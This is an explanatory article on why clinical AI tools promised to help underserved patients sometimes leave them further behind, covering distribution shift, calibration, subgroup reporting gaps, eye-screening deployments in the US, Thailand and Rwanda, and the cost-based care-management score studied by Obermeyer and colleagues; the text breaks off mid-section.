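# Why promised equity gains from clinical AI reverse under distribution shift

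## What do clinical AI tools promise underserved patients, and what counts as a reversal?

Clinical AI tools are computer programs that find patterns in medical data to inform decisions about patients or, in a few cases, to make them. Some read images, such as photographs of the retina. Others use a patient's records to estimate their risk of falling ill or needing a hospital bed. Newer ones use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to comment on a clinician's notes during the visit. The makers and buyers of these tools often present them as a remedy for unequal care. US states are spending part of the $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program on AI for rural health organisations, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has told senators that AI nurses can give rural patients "concierge care". In *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as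 a Rural Healthcare Solution*, Zionts and Tahir (2026) cite several reports that found little evidence so far that AI has improved access or health in rural areas.

Underserved patients get less care, or later care, than others with the same need because of race, income, sex, language or where they live. A tool brings an equity gain when it improves access, accuracy or the allocation of care and the underserved group benefits at least as much as everyone else. In a reversal, the underserved group ends up worse off than it would have been without the tool, or further behind other groups. Researchers often trace reversals to distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Such shifts explain many reversals, but not all. A tool can fail a group even at the hospital that built it, without any shift, because its developers trained it to predict the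 wrong thing.

### The three promises

Clinical AI promises to improve access by offering tests where no specialist works. Diabetes damages the eyes of about a third of the people who have it, usually without early symptoms, so American guidelines recommend a yearly eye examination. Many patients never get one. According to the trial protocol *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*, fewer than a third of federally qualified health centers, the US clinics whose patients often lack insurance, money or transport, offer eye care on site. LumineticsCore, an AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, reads retinal images in the primary care clinic and returns a diagnosis without an eye doctor.

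Johns Hopkins Medicine began installing an autonomous AI system for diabetic eye disease in some of its clinics in 2020. Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, found that the share of diabetic patients who got their yearly eye test rose from 46.1% in 2019 to 54.5% in 2021 at the clinics that adopted the system, and stayed near 40% at those that did not. At the adopting clinics, the share rose 12.2 percentage points among Black patients and 5.8 among White patients. Clinics were not randomly assigned to the system, and the study counted only completed tests, so we don't know how many patients with a positive result went on to see an ophthalmologist. Still, this is about the most direct evidence the field has of an equity gain in access.

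The accuracy promise is that AI will help patients who reach a clinic but get the wrong diagnosis or treatment there. In low- and middle-income countries, people who had already reached the health system account for 60% of deaths from treatable conditions. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a reason for testing an AI tool in Kenya. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the wealthy countries of the OECD. Much of Kenya's primary care therefore falls to clinical officers, who train for three years and then work a supervised internship. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gives its clinical officers a tool named AI Consult. A language model checks the visit notes as the officer types them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer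 must open a red warning before going on, but may disregard the advice.

A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that without the AI tool she would have sent home an infant with a heart defect. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits and found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Staff of Penda and OpenAI conducted the study, and the tool uses OpenAI's model. Agweyu and colleagues then randomised 103 officers to work with or without the tool. Those with it again recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients, and the adjusted difference was not significant. Failures were rare enough that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The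 promise of greater accuracy has therefore held up for clinicians' decisions, but nobody has yet shown that patients do better as a result.

The promise of clinical AI in allocating care is that scarce extra help will go to the sickest patients. Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so health systems usually rely on a risk score to choose who gets in. At the hospital studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and the hospital asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Tools of this kind score roughly 200 million Americans each year, according to industry estimates. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management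 Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that care management typically reaches only 3% to 5% of enrollees in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

Allocation by score rests on a chain of two assumptions: that the score tracks need, and that the neediest patients gain the most from help. Either can break. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, who has very high predicted costs and no present use for a care coordinator, whereas somebody who has just started insulin may score lower and need a phone call this week. When one group of clinics in Washington State began to rank high-risk patients by predicted benefit, emergency and hospital visits there fell relative to clinics that kept ranking by risk. (The clinics were not randomised, and a company that provides the care took part in the study.)

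### From a risk score to a decision

Most clinical AI tools, from eye tests to care-management scores, work in the same few steps. Suppose developers have the records of 1,000 past patients, 100 of whom turned out to have some disease. Each record has a label, the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict, here "disease" or "no disease". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The model can then estimate a new patient's risk, say 14%.

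Before a clinic can act on a predicted risk of, say, 14%, somebody has to set a decision threshold, the score above which the clinic flags, refers or enrols a patient. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that this choice should rest on medical grounds, not on which cut-off gives the best value of a statistic. Their example, the ADNEX model, estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10% for the more extensive operation, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave defensible thresholds from 5% to 40%.

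The imaginary model now runs on 1,000 new patients, of whom 100 have the disease, so the prevalence is 10%. It flags 260 people, of whom 80 have the disease and 180 are false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 80%. Its false-negative rate, the share that it misses, is 20%. Lowering the threshold will catch more of the 100 cases but also cause more false alarms.

Prevalence matters for fairness even when sensitivity is equal, because a test misses more cases in a group where the disease is more common. The eye-screening protocol gives the prevalence of sight-threatening retinal disease as 8.7% for Black people and 3.6% for White people with diabetes. A test with 80% sensitivity in both groups would miss about 17 cases in every 1,000 Black patients and about 7 in every 1,000 White patients.

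Published reports of clinical models often lead with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the decision threshold. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, which had an AUC of 0.91 among 894 women. Dividing every risk estimate by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold.

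That division destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and the rate at which the outcome occurs. If 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 20% have the disease, the model is well calibrated at that score. A model can be well calibrated overall but not within a group. If 30 of every 100 group B patients with a score of 20% have the disease, the score understates their risk by a third. At that rate, a group B patient whose true risk is 12% gets a score of 8% and falls below a 10% threshold, while a patient from another group with the same true risk would clear it.

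### Three outcomes that look alike from a distance

Suppose that without a tool, doctors catch 80% of cases in group A and 70% in group B, the underserved group. The fairness gap, the difference between groups in a stated measure, is 10 percentage points in sensitivity. After the clinic adopts a tool, these rates could change in several ways.

| | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group B | Fairness gap |
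|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Equity gain | 84% | 78% | 6 points |
| Both gain, the gap widens | 92% | 75% | 17 points |
| Group B loses | 90% | 62% | 28 points |

When both groups gain and the gap widens, group B's missed cases fall from 30 in every 100 to 25. This still counts as a reversal because the promise was to help the underserved group catch up, and that group is now further behind. Switching the tool off would restore the old 10-point gap, but group B would have five more missed cases in every 100. In the last row, by contrast, group B's missed cases rise from 30 to 38, so switching the tool off for those patients would help them.

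An overall average hides the difference. If group A supplies 80% of the cases, as a majority group might, doctors on their own catch 78% of all cases and the tool in the last row catches 84.4%. A hospital that looked only at the total would record a success even though the underserved group did worse.

The row labelled "without the tool" is just as easy to overlook. If a tool has a sensitivity of 92% in one group and 75% in another, there is a 17-point fairness gap, but we can't tell from those figures alone whether the tool narrowed a larger gap, widened a smaller one or left it unchanged. Any claim of a reversal needs the baseline without the tool, or at least a good argument about what it would have been.

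The same categories apply to access, measured as the share of patients who get tested. In the Johns Hopkins clinics, Black and White patients started with nearly equal testing rates (45.5% and 45.7%), and Black patients ended with a higher one. In the same clinics, testing rose by 8.9 points among patients who preferred English but by only 2.8 among those who preferred another language, which widened the gap from less than one point to seven. This appears to be the milder kind of reversal, in which both groups gain but the gap widens. The evidence is weak, though, because only 130 patients in the 2021 data preferred another language, and the uncertainty range for their change runs from a fall of 9.1 points to a rise of 14.7.

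A gap can also widen while the tool works equally well for everyone it reaches. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that clinics serving minority, rural and low-income communities have been slower to adopt the autonomous eye test. Patients elsewhere therefore benefit more, a disparity that testing the model's accuracy would not detect.

### Failures that come with a move, and failures that were there already

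The development site is where a model's makers trained and tested it, and the deployment site is where clinicians use it on patients. Distribution shift is any difference between the data from the two sites, which can come from differences in patients, equipment, disease rates, or habits of ordering tests and keeping records. The two sites may be the same hospital a few years apart.

Some shifts come from routine changes in hospital practice. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a model to predict deaths among patients at seven Toronto hospitals and looked for changes in the data that might worsen its predictions. At one hospital, a change in how many of two common blood tests the staff ordered registered as a shift. At two others, a switch to a more sensitive test for heart damage did not, although most people would have expected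 it to. Models from academic hospitals carried over to community hospitals, but models from community hospitals did not carry over to academic ones.

Distribution shift can lower a model's AUC. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, describe a speech test for Parkinson's disease whose AUC was 0.889 on a random split of its own data but fell to 0.821 and 0.784 on patients from clinics the model had not been trained on. These figures cover all patients, so the drop for an underserved group has to be measured separately.

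Clinical AI tools can also fail underserved patients without a distribution shift. The care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined predicted the cost of care instead of illness, so it was wrong about Black patients' needs from the start. More data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault as long as the developers kept checking predictions against costs, because the model predicted costs well.

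In practice, it can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. The model in the last row of the table has a sensitivity of 90% in group A and 62% in group B. If group B supplies 5% of the cases at the development site, overall sensitivity there is 88.6%, which looks acceptable. At a hospital where group B supplies half the cases, overall sensitivity drops to 76%, even though the model performs exactly as it did before in each group. The drop comes from the change in patient mix, but it could easily be mistaken for a problem at the new hospital. Sensitivity in group B was already 62% at the development site, and a breakdown by group would have shown this if the site had enough group B cases to measure it.

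## How often do the promised gains reverse in practice?

Nobody knows how often clinical AI tools leave underserved patients worse off or further behind other patients. Finding out would require a representative sample of the tools in use, results for each patient group, and a measure of how each group fared without the tool. Regulators publish lists of authorised tools, but results by group are scarce, and comparisons with earlier care are scarcer still. The available evidence consists of counts of how often this information is missing and close studies of a few deployments.

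### The missing base rate

By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,430 devices that use AI, 331 of them that year, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency publishes the evidence summaries that makers submit. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and excluded 586 that had no relevant evidence on fairness or five other aspects of trustworthiness. Of the remaining 519, 130 had some evidence on fairness, such as results by subgroup or a step taken to reduce bias. That is 25% of the 519, but only 12% of the original 1,105. Among the 519, the share rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, although few makers quantified the gap between groups.

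Several of the most quoted counts measure only whether a summary describes the people in the test data. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries reported patients' sex for 43.5% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and race or ethnicity for 15.5%. An earlier review of 692 devices, which the paper cites, found race or ethnicity for 3.6% and no information on age for 81.6%. Reporting has improved from a very low base, but a maker can still state that 12% of the test patients were Black without disclosing whether the tool worked for them.

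Journal articles also rarely report results by demographic group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 published validation studies of radiology products on the market. Only 77 gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the tool's results for that group. Fifty-nine did so for sex, 40 for age and eight for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were no more likely than older ones to give subgroup results, and the team found no sign that manufacturer sponsorship made a difference. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found an explicit equity or subgroup analysis in 20 of 275 records. For Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* reports that no approved product came with results by age, sex or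 ethnicity.

Missing subgroup results are evidence neither of hidden harm nor of the absence of a serious problem, as arithmetic from Walston and colleagues shows. If a tool catches a share S of all cases, and a group supplies a share x of them, the lowest possible sensitivity in that group is 1 − (1 − S)/x, or zero if that is negative. This minimum assumes that as many of the missed cases as possible fall in that group. Published studies of one widely tested chest X-ray product, Lunit Insight CXR, averaged 84% sensitivity, and women made up 47% of the patients. If women also supplied 47% of the cases, sensitivity among women could be anywhere from 66% to 100%, depending on how many of the missed cases were in men. On the same assumption, the range for Asian patients, who make up about 14% of a typical dataset, is 0% to 100%, so a hospital can't learn anything about sensitivity in that group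 from the overall figure.

Some results by patient group are missing because studies had too few patients to measure them reliably. Walston and colleagues estimate that when 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, a study needs about 1,400 patients of each sex to measure a sensitivity near 90% precisely in both. One study they checked had 1,232 patients in total, and 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined may be too small for the comparison. A maker that doesn't report results by group may not have tested for differences, may have had too few patients to detect them, or may have unpublished results. Salih and colleagues say their method can't distinguish tests that weren't done from tests that weren't reported.

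We also can't apply the failure rate among studies that reported subgroups to the rest. Almarie and colleagues cite a review of AI in cardiology in which nine of 11 studies found significant differences in performance between racial and ethnic groups. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* likewise found differences in several US imaging tools. Researchers who suspect a gap are more likely to look for one, which raises the rate, while companies that find a gap have a reason not to report it, which lowers the rate. It is unclear which effect is larger. A difference in performance also doesn't show a reversal without a baseline to compare it with.

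A count of reversals depends on which groups researchers compare, and even a complete set of demographic results would miss some failures. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on about 22,000 images. Sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across recorded categories such as sex, age, race and type of X-ray, but from 10% to 98% when an algorithm clustered images that looked alike to the model. The clusters matched features such as the angle of the X-ray or the presence of a pacemaker more closely than race or sex.

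### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's diabetic eye-screening system in Thailand is the best-known case of a tool that worked well on stored images but ran into problems in clinics. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses in local clinics already photographed patients' eyes, but sent the images to an ophthalmologist elsewhere and could wait weeks for a reply. The AI system was meant to give a result within minutes.

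For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at 11 Thai clinics. To avoid wrong readings, the system rejected any photograph below a set quality. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Most clinics had no room that staff could darken for photography, so many photographs came out too dim or blurred. Each image also had to be uploaded to a remote server. When the internet connection failed for two hours at one clinic, nurses screened about 100 patients that day instead of the usual 200.

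The study protocol sent patients with rejected images to a specialist at another hospital, which for some meant a long journey and a day without pay. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for that reason. One said she could read some of the blurry photographs the system had rejected. Patients whose images were rejected were arguably worse off than before, when an ophthalmologist might have read the same image without asking them to travel. Patients with clear photographs, however, got an answer weeks earlier. Nobody added up the two effects, so although the study is good evidence of how a promised gain can fail, it is poor evidence on whether the clinics' patients lost overall. The team later changed the protocol so that specialists reviewed rejected images before anyone had to travel.

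The system's accuracy held up. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for retinal specialists who read the same images, and both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without it. Staff referred 31.5% of patients, including those with unreadable images or poor eyesight. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether more patients got treatment in time. Still, the problems it found were in lighting, connections and referral rules, which a clinic can fix without retraining the model.

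### Help that widens a gap between patients

In Thailand the difficulty was getting a usable result, but a diagnostic aid that returns good results can also leave one group further behind, because doctors act on its advice unevenly. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries. The doctors gave their own diagnoses, then saw an AI system's suggestion and could change their answers.

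Without AI, the dermatologists named the right disease 38% of the time and the primary care doctors 19%, and both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. AI suggestions raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third in relative terms. Dermatologists improved about equally on light and dark skin. Primary care doctors improved on both but more on light skin, so their accuracy gap widened, which is the milder kind of reversal.

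The researchers had built the AI system to perform equally well on light and dark skin, even though collections of skin photographs usually contain few images of dark skin, so testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem. A likely explanation is that doctors who have rarely seen a disease on dark skin can't tell when the AI's suggestion is right, and so reject good advice more often, but the experiment did not establish this. Unlike in a clinic, the doctors saw only a photograph, could not ask questions and had nothing at stake. The gap among primary care doctors still matters because such tools are meant to help them.

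### Who gains from tools already in use

Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, come closest to surveying the whole field. They found 510 studies, published up to January 2024, of AI tools that had regulatory approval or were in clinical use. They excluded 339 because data on patients or performance were incomplete, which left 171 studies covering 209,772 patients.

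The AI tools were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for human practitioners. That lead came from studies in the country or city where the developers built the tool, in which the AI scored 82.9% and practitioners 77.3%. In studies in a different country or city, the AI scored 74.1% and practitioners 76.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI led by 3.9 points for White and Asian patients together (82.0% against 78.1%), but by half a point for Black and multiracial patients (79.7% against 79.2%).

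As a crude illustration, if hospitals replaced practitioners with these tools, Black and multiracial patients would go from 1.1 points ahead of White and Asian patients to 2.3 points behind, even though the tools would do no worse for them than practitioners do. In lower-middle-income countries, the AI scored 76.7% and practitioners 82.2%, which would be an outright loss for patients if the difference is real. That comparison rests on roughly eight groups of patients, and Chen and colleagues found the difference far from significant. They interpret such results as rough parity between AI and clinicians, but with so few studies, the data are also compatible with a substantial loss.

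Other weaknesses make the figures hard to use as a base rate. Where a study did not report race, Chen and colleagues inferred it from the country, so "White" and "Asian" partly stand for Europe and East Asia. Different groups appear in different studies, often of different diseases. The measure is accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, which can be high even when a tool misses many cases of a rare disease. The figures also compare AI with clinicians, but in most clinics a clinician sees the AI's output and then decides.

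### Where the gain held

The strongest evidence of an equity gain comes from eye tests that an AI system completes during a routine diabetes visit. At the Johns Hopkins clinics, testing rose more among Black patients than among White patients, but there was no randomised comparison. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21, from a racially and ethnically diverse population. They were assigned to either an AI eye test on the spot or the usual referral with some education about why it mattered. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye test, against 22% of the others. The AI flagged 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) went on to see an eye doctor.

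The 100% completion rate is less surprising because the researchers offered the test at a visit the patients were already attending. With the usual referral, a family has to book another appointment, travel to it and perhaps lose a day's wages. The AI test was designed to remove most of those steps for patients without disease.

In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy on Referral Service Uptake in a Low-Resource Setting*, Mathenge, Whitestone and colleagues (2022) randomised 275 patients in Rwanda who needed a referral to hear so either immediately, from the AI reading, or several days later, from a human one. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended the referral, against 39.6% of those who waited. Nearly half of the patients told immediately still did not go. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a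 cluster-randomized trial*, Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) randomised the working days of a retina clinic in Bangladesh. Specialists completed 1.59 patient visits an hour on days with the AI test and 1.14 on days without it. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the American system, is an author of the Bangladeshi trial and of the trial in young people.

These deployments differed from the early Thai one in the care patients would have had without the AI. Most of the young Americans would have had no eye test that year, so even an imperfect one was a gain. The Thai patients were already getting a photograph and, eventually, a specialist's opinion, which the AI system put at risk whenever it rejected an image. The successful projects also gave patients their results before they left and had somewhere to send those who tested positive. None of this required a better model.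 These cases suggest that a tool is safest for underserved patients when it provides care they would otherwise lack, and riskier when it replaces care that was slow but worked.

### Who gets the tools at all

The AI eye test has spread slowly to clinics in poor, rural and minority communities, and hospitals' use of AI is also uneven. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI linked to their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in the same survey the share was 86% among hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37% among independent ones.

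Liu (2026), in *Telehealth Scale and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tiers Across Clinical and Operational Domains*, analysed 6,173 US acute care hospitals and found that rural location was associated with lower predicted adoption of clinical AI. *AI Adoption in US Cancer Centers* cites studies in which hospitals serving the most deprived neighbourhoods were significantly less likely to adopt AI than those in the least deprived.

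In the doctoral dissertation *The great equalizer?*, Johnson (2026) measured how far Americans travel to reach hospitals that use AI. About 71% live within 30 minutes of one. The worst-served tenth of the population travels about 61 miles to reach one, compared with about 11 miles to reach any hospital. Johnson also found lower rates of premature death where hospitals had automated routine tasks with AI, but hospitals that can afford AI tend to be in places that are healthier for other reasons, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for those differences.

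Whether patients are worse off without an AI tool depends on the tool. A rural hospital without an AI eye test probably misses some disease, but a hospital that never bought a care-management score based on costs has spared its Black patients a known harm. Adoption figures include both kinds of tool, along with software for scheduling and other office work, so they are a better measure of how large the access gap might be than of how much it harms patients' health.

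The divide is wider between countries. In the studies that Chen and colleagues analysed, 95.1% of patient groups came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries and none came from a low-income country, although the Rwandan trial shows that studies in low-income countries exist. In the opinion article *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that exporting models across this divide makes the problem worse at each stage. Developers train on data that leave out the receiving country's patients, equipment and living conditions. They then judge the model by an overall score, which hides poor performance in some groups. After the sale, local clinicians often have no way to get errors corrected. The article cites a review of frameworks for buying and monitoring AI, of which 84% covered planning, 24% covered continuous improvement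 and none explained when to retire a tool.

On this view, adding more diverse patients to the training data would not be enough, because the people who control the model would still be far from those who live with its mistakes. The argument is persuasive about accountability, but the evidence that exported models will fail is mixed. Google's system read Thai retinas at least as well as local specialists did, and eye-screening AI brought measurable gains in Rwanda and Bangladesh. In all three places, though, local clinicians took part in the research and somebody measured the results, and Tinco Aliaga and colleagues say both are usually missing.

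### How strong is the evidence?

Randomised trials with real patients are the best evidence, and they mostly show gains, but there are few of them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found six such trials among the 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The eye-screening trials measured tests, referrals and clinic visits, but not whether patients kept their sight. Trials may also overstate the gains, because researchers tend to choose tools and clinics that they expect to do well.

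Even a good trial rarely shows whether a tool narrowed a gap, because that requires comparing the tool's effects in different groups. If two groups are the same size, detecting a difference in effect between them as large as the tool's overall effect takes about four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect. If the underserved group makes up a fifth of the patients, it takes more than six times as many. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult was too small even to rule out a modest benefit across all its patients.

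Field studies such as the one in the Thai clinics rank next. They reveal problems that trial protocols don't anticipate, such as a room that staff can't darken, but without a comparison group they can't show how patients would have fared without the AI. The Johns Hopkins study ranks a step higher because it had comparison clinics.

Most of the evidence for unequal performance comes from retrospective tests, in which researchers run a model on stored records or images. These tests are cheap, can include hundreds of thousands of patients, and are good at detecting gaps in sensitivity. But they seldom include the baseline, how well clinicians perform without AI in each group. The studies that Chen and colleagues pooled did include clinicians, but compared them with AI working alone.

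The experiment by Groh and colleagues is a simulation, but it shows as reliably as a randomised trial would that the AI suggestions changed the doctors' answers, and for whom. How far the result applies to patients in a consulting room is unknown. Computer simulations of whole health systems are weaker evidence because they depend on modellers' assumptions about who seeks care and who follows advice. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues cite simulations in which a model with equal accuracy across groups still produced unequal outcomes. Such simulations can show that a reversal is possible, but not how many hospitals have had one.

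## Why did predicting cost steer extra care away from sicker Black patients?

Most retrospective tests can only measure a gap in performance, because outsiders can't see how a company built its tool. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the care-management score's gap to one design decision because they had its inputs, its training label, the scores themselves and the patients' later medical records. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the makers had trained the score to predict whose care would cost the most.

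### What the score did

The records came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. They included 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as White. All of them had insurance, about 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65. A lack of insurance therefore can't explain the findings.

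The commercial algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It used the patient's age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital ranked its patients by predicted cost. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the care-management programme automatically. Family doctors received some background on patients above the 55th percentile, but no prompt about anyone below that.

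On average, the algorithm rated the two groups about the same, at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for White patients. Care for Black patients cost 12% more a year ($8,442 against $7,540), but they were much sicker, with 58% more active chronic illnesses (an average of 1.90 against 1.20).

### Equal scores, unequal health

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score was not an accurate measure of need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

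Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier trials and long-term studies to calculate that gaps of this size correspond to differences in the death rate of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for diabetes.

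They then made the same comparison for cost, and the gap nearly disappeared. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was well calibrated for cost in both groups, with a small remaining error that underestimated Black patients' costs.

The score could predict cost accurately and still underestimate how sick Black patients were, because the hospital and insurers spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. They also had less inpatient surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and more dialysis.

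Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, and the programme takes anyone whose predicted cost reaches $8,000. Even if every prediction is exactly right, a White patient qualifies with four conditions while a Black patient needs five, so ranking patients by predicted cost does not correctly rank them by how sick they are.

The data don't fully explain why equally sick Black patients cost less. Poorer patients face obstacles that insurance doesn't remove, such as long journeys, jobs they can't leave and children they can't leave alone. The relationship with doctors seems to matter as well. In an Oakland trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care. Whatever the causes, Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in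 *The long road to fairer algorithms* that treatment patients can't get is cheaper by definition, so a model trained on spending will score those patients as needing little.

### How many Black patients should have qualified?

To estimate the size of the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a score with no health gap between the races. They compared the number of chronic conditions in a White patient just above the 97th percentile and a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the White patient was healthier. They repeated this until the next pair was equally sick. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

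These two percentages are the Black share of the small group above the line, which the hospital had identified for help without necessarily enrolling everyone in it. People often misread them. The abstract of *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* describes them as the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help, which sounds as if nearly half of all Black patients would have got into the programme.

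The 46.5% is also probably higher than any real score would produce. The simulation let a sick Black patient below the line replace a healthier White patient above it, but never gave a sick White patient below the line the same chance. It also used patients' actual later health, which no model knows in advance. The figure is useful for judging how badly the original ranking fitted patients' health, but not for predicting who would get in under a better one.

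The team's second experiment gives a more realistic forecast. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in their label, which was total cost for the first, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) for the second, and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year for the third. The table shows what the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model accounted for.

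| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The top group's share of all costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%, so a hospital that wanted only to find its most expensive patients would do worse with the new label. But it would find more illness and almost as much avoidable cost.

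All three labels look reasonable, and each model predicted its own outcome and the other two fairly well. A developer choosing between the labels on overall accuracy would have had little reason to suspect that the choice would make such a difference by race.

### Did doctors correct the score?

Doctors had some say in who enrolled, so a hospital might hope they would notice a sick patient whom the score had ranked too low. The programme enrolled 1.3% of patients in a given year, fewer than the 3% who scored above the automatic cutoff, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black.

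Obermeyer and colleagues compared that figure with the result of enrolling patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the actual enrolment rate. The programme would then have been 18.3% Black, and the difference from the actual figure is well within chance. If doctors had instead picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile, the programme would have been 26.9% Black. If they had ignored the score and enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health, it would have been 29.2% Black.

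Doctors also didn't seem to choose the sicker patients of either race. The enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample and the random picks had 3.4%, so a hospital couldn't have relied on its doctors to catch this error. These figures don't quite prove that doctors followed the score blindly, because enrolment also depended on things the simulation left out, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. Some doctors may also have chosen patients they expected to cooperate or improve, which a count of conditions doesn't capture.

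### Why an audit on the training label passes it

Two results count against distribution shift as the explanation. The manufacturer had trained the algorithm on national data, and the hospital's patients might have differed from the national ones. But when the team trained its own cost model on the hospital's patients, the top group was only 14.1% Black, so local training did not help. The manufacturer also later found the same pattern in its own national data.

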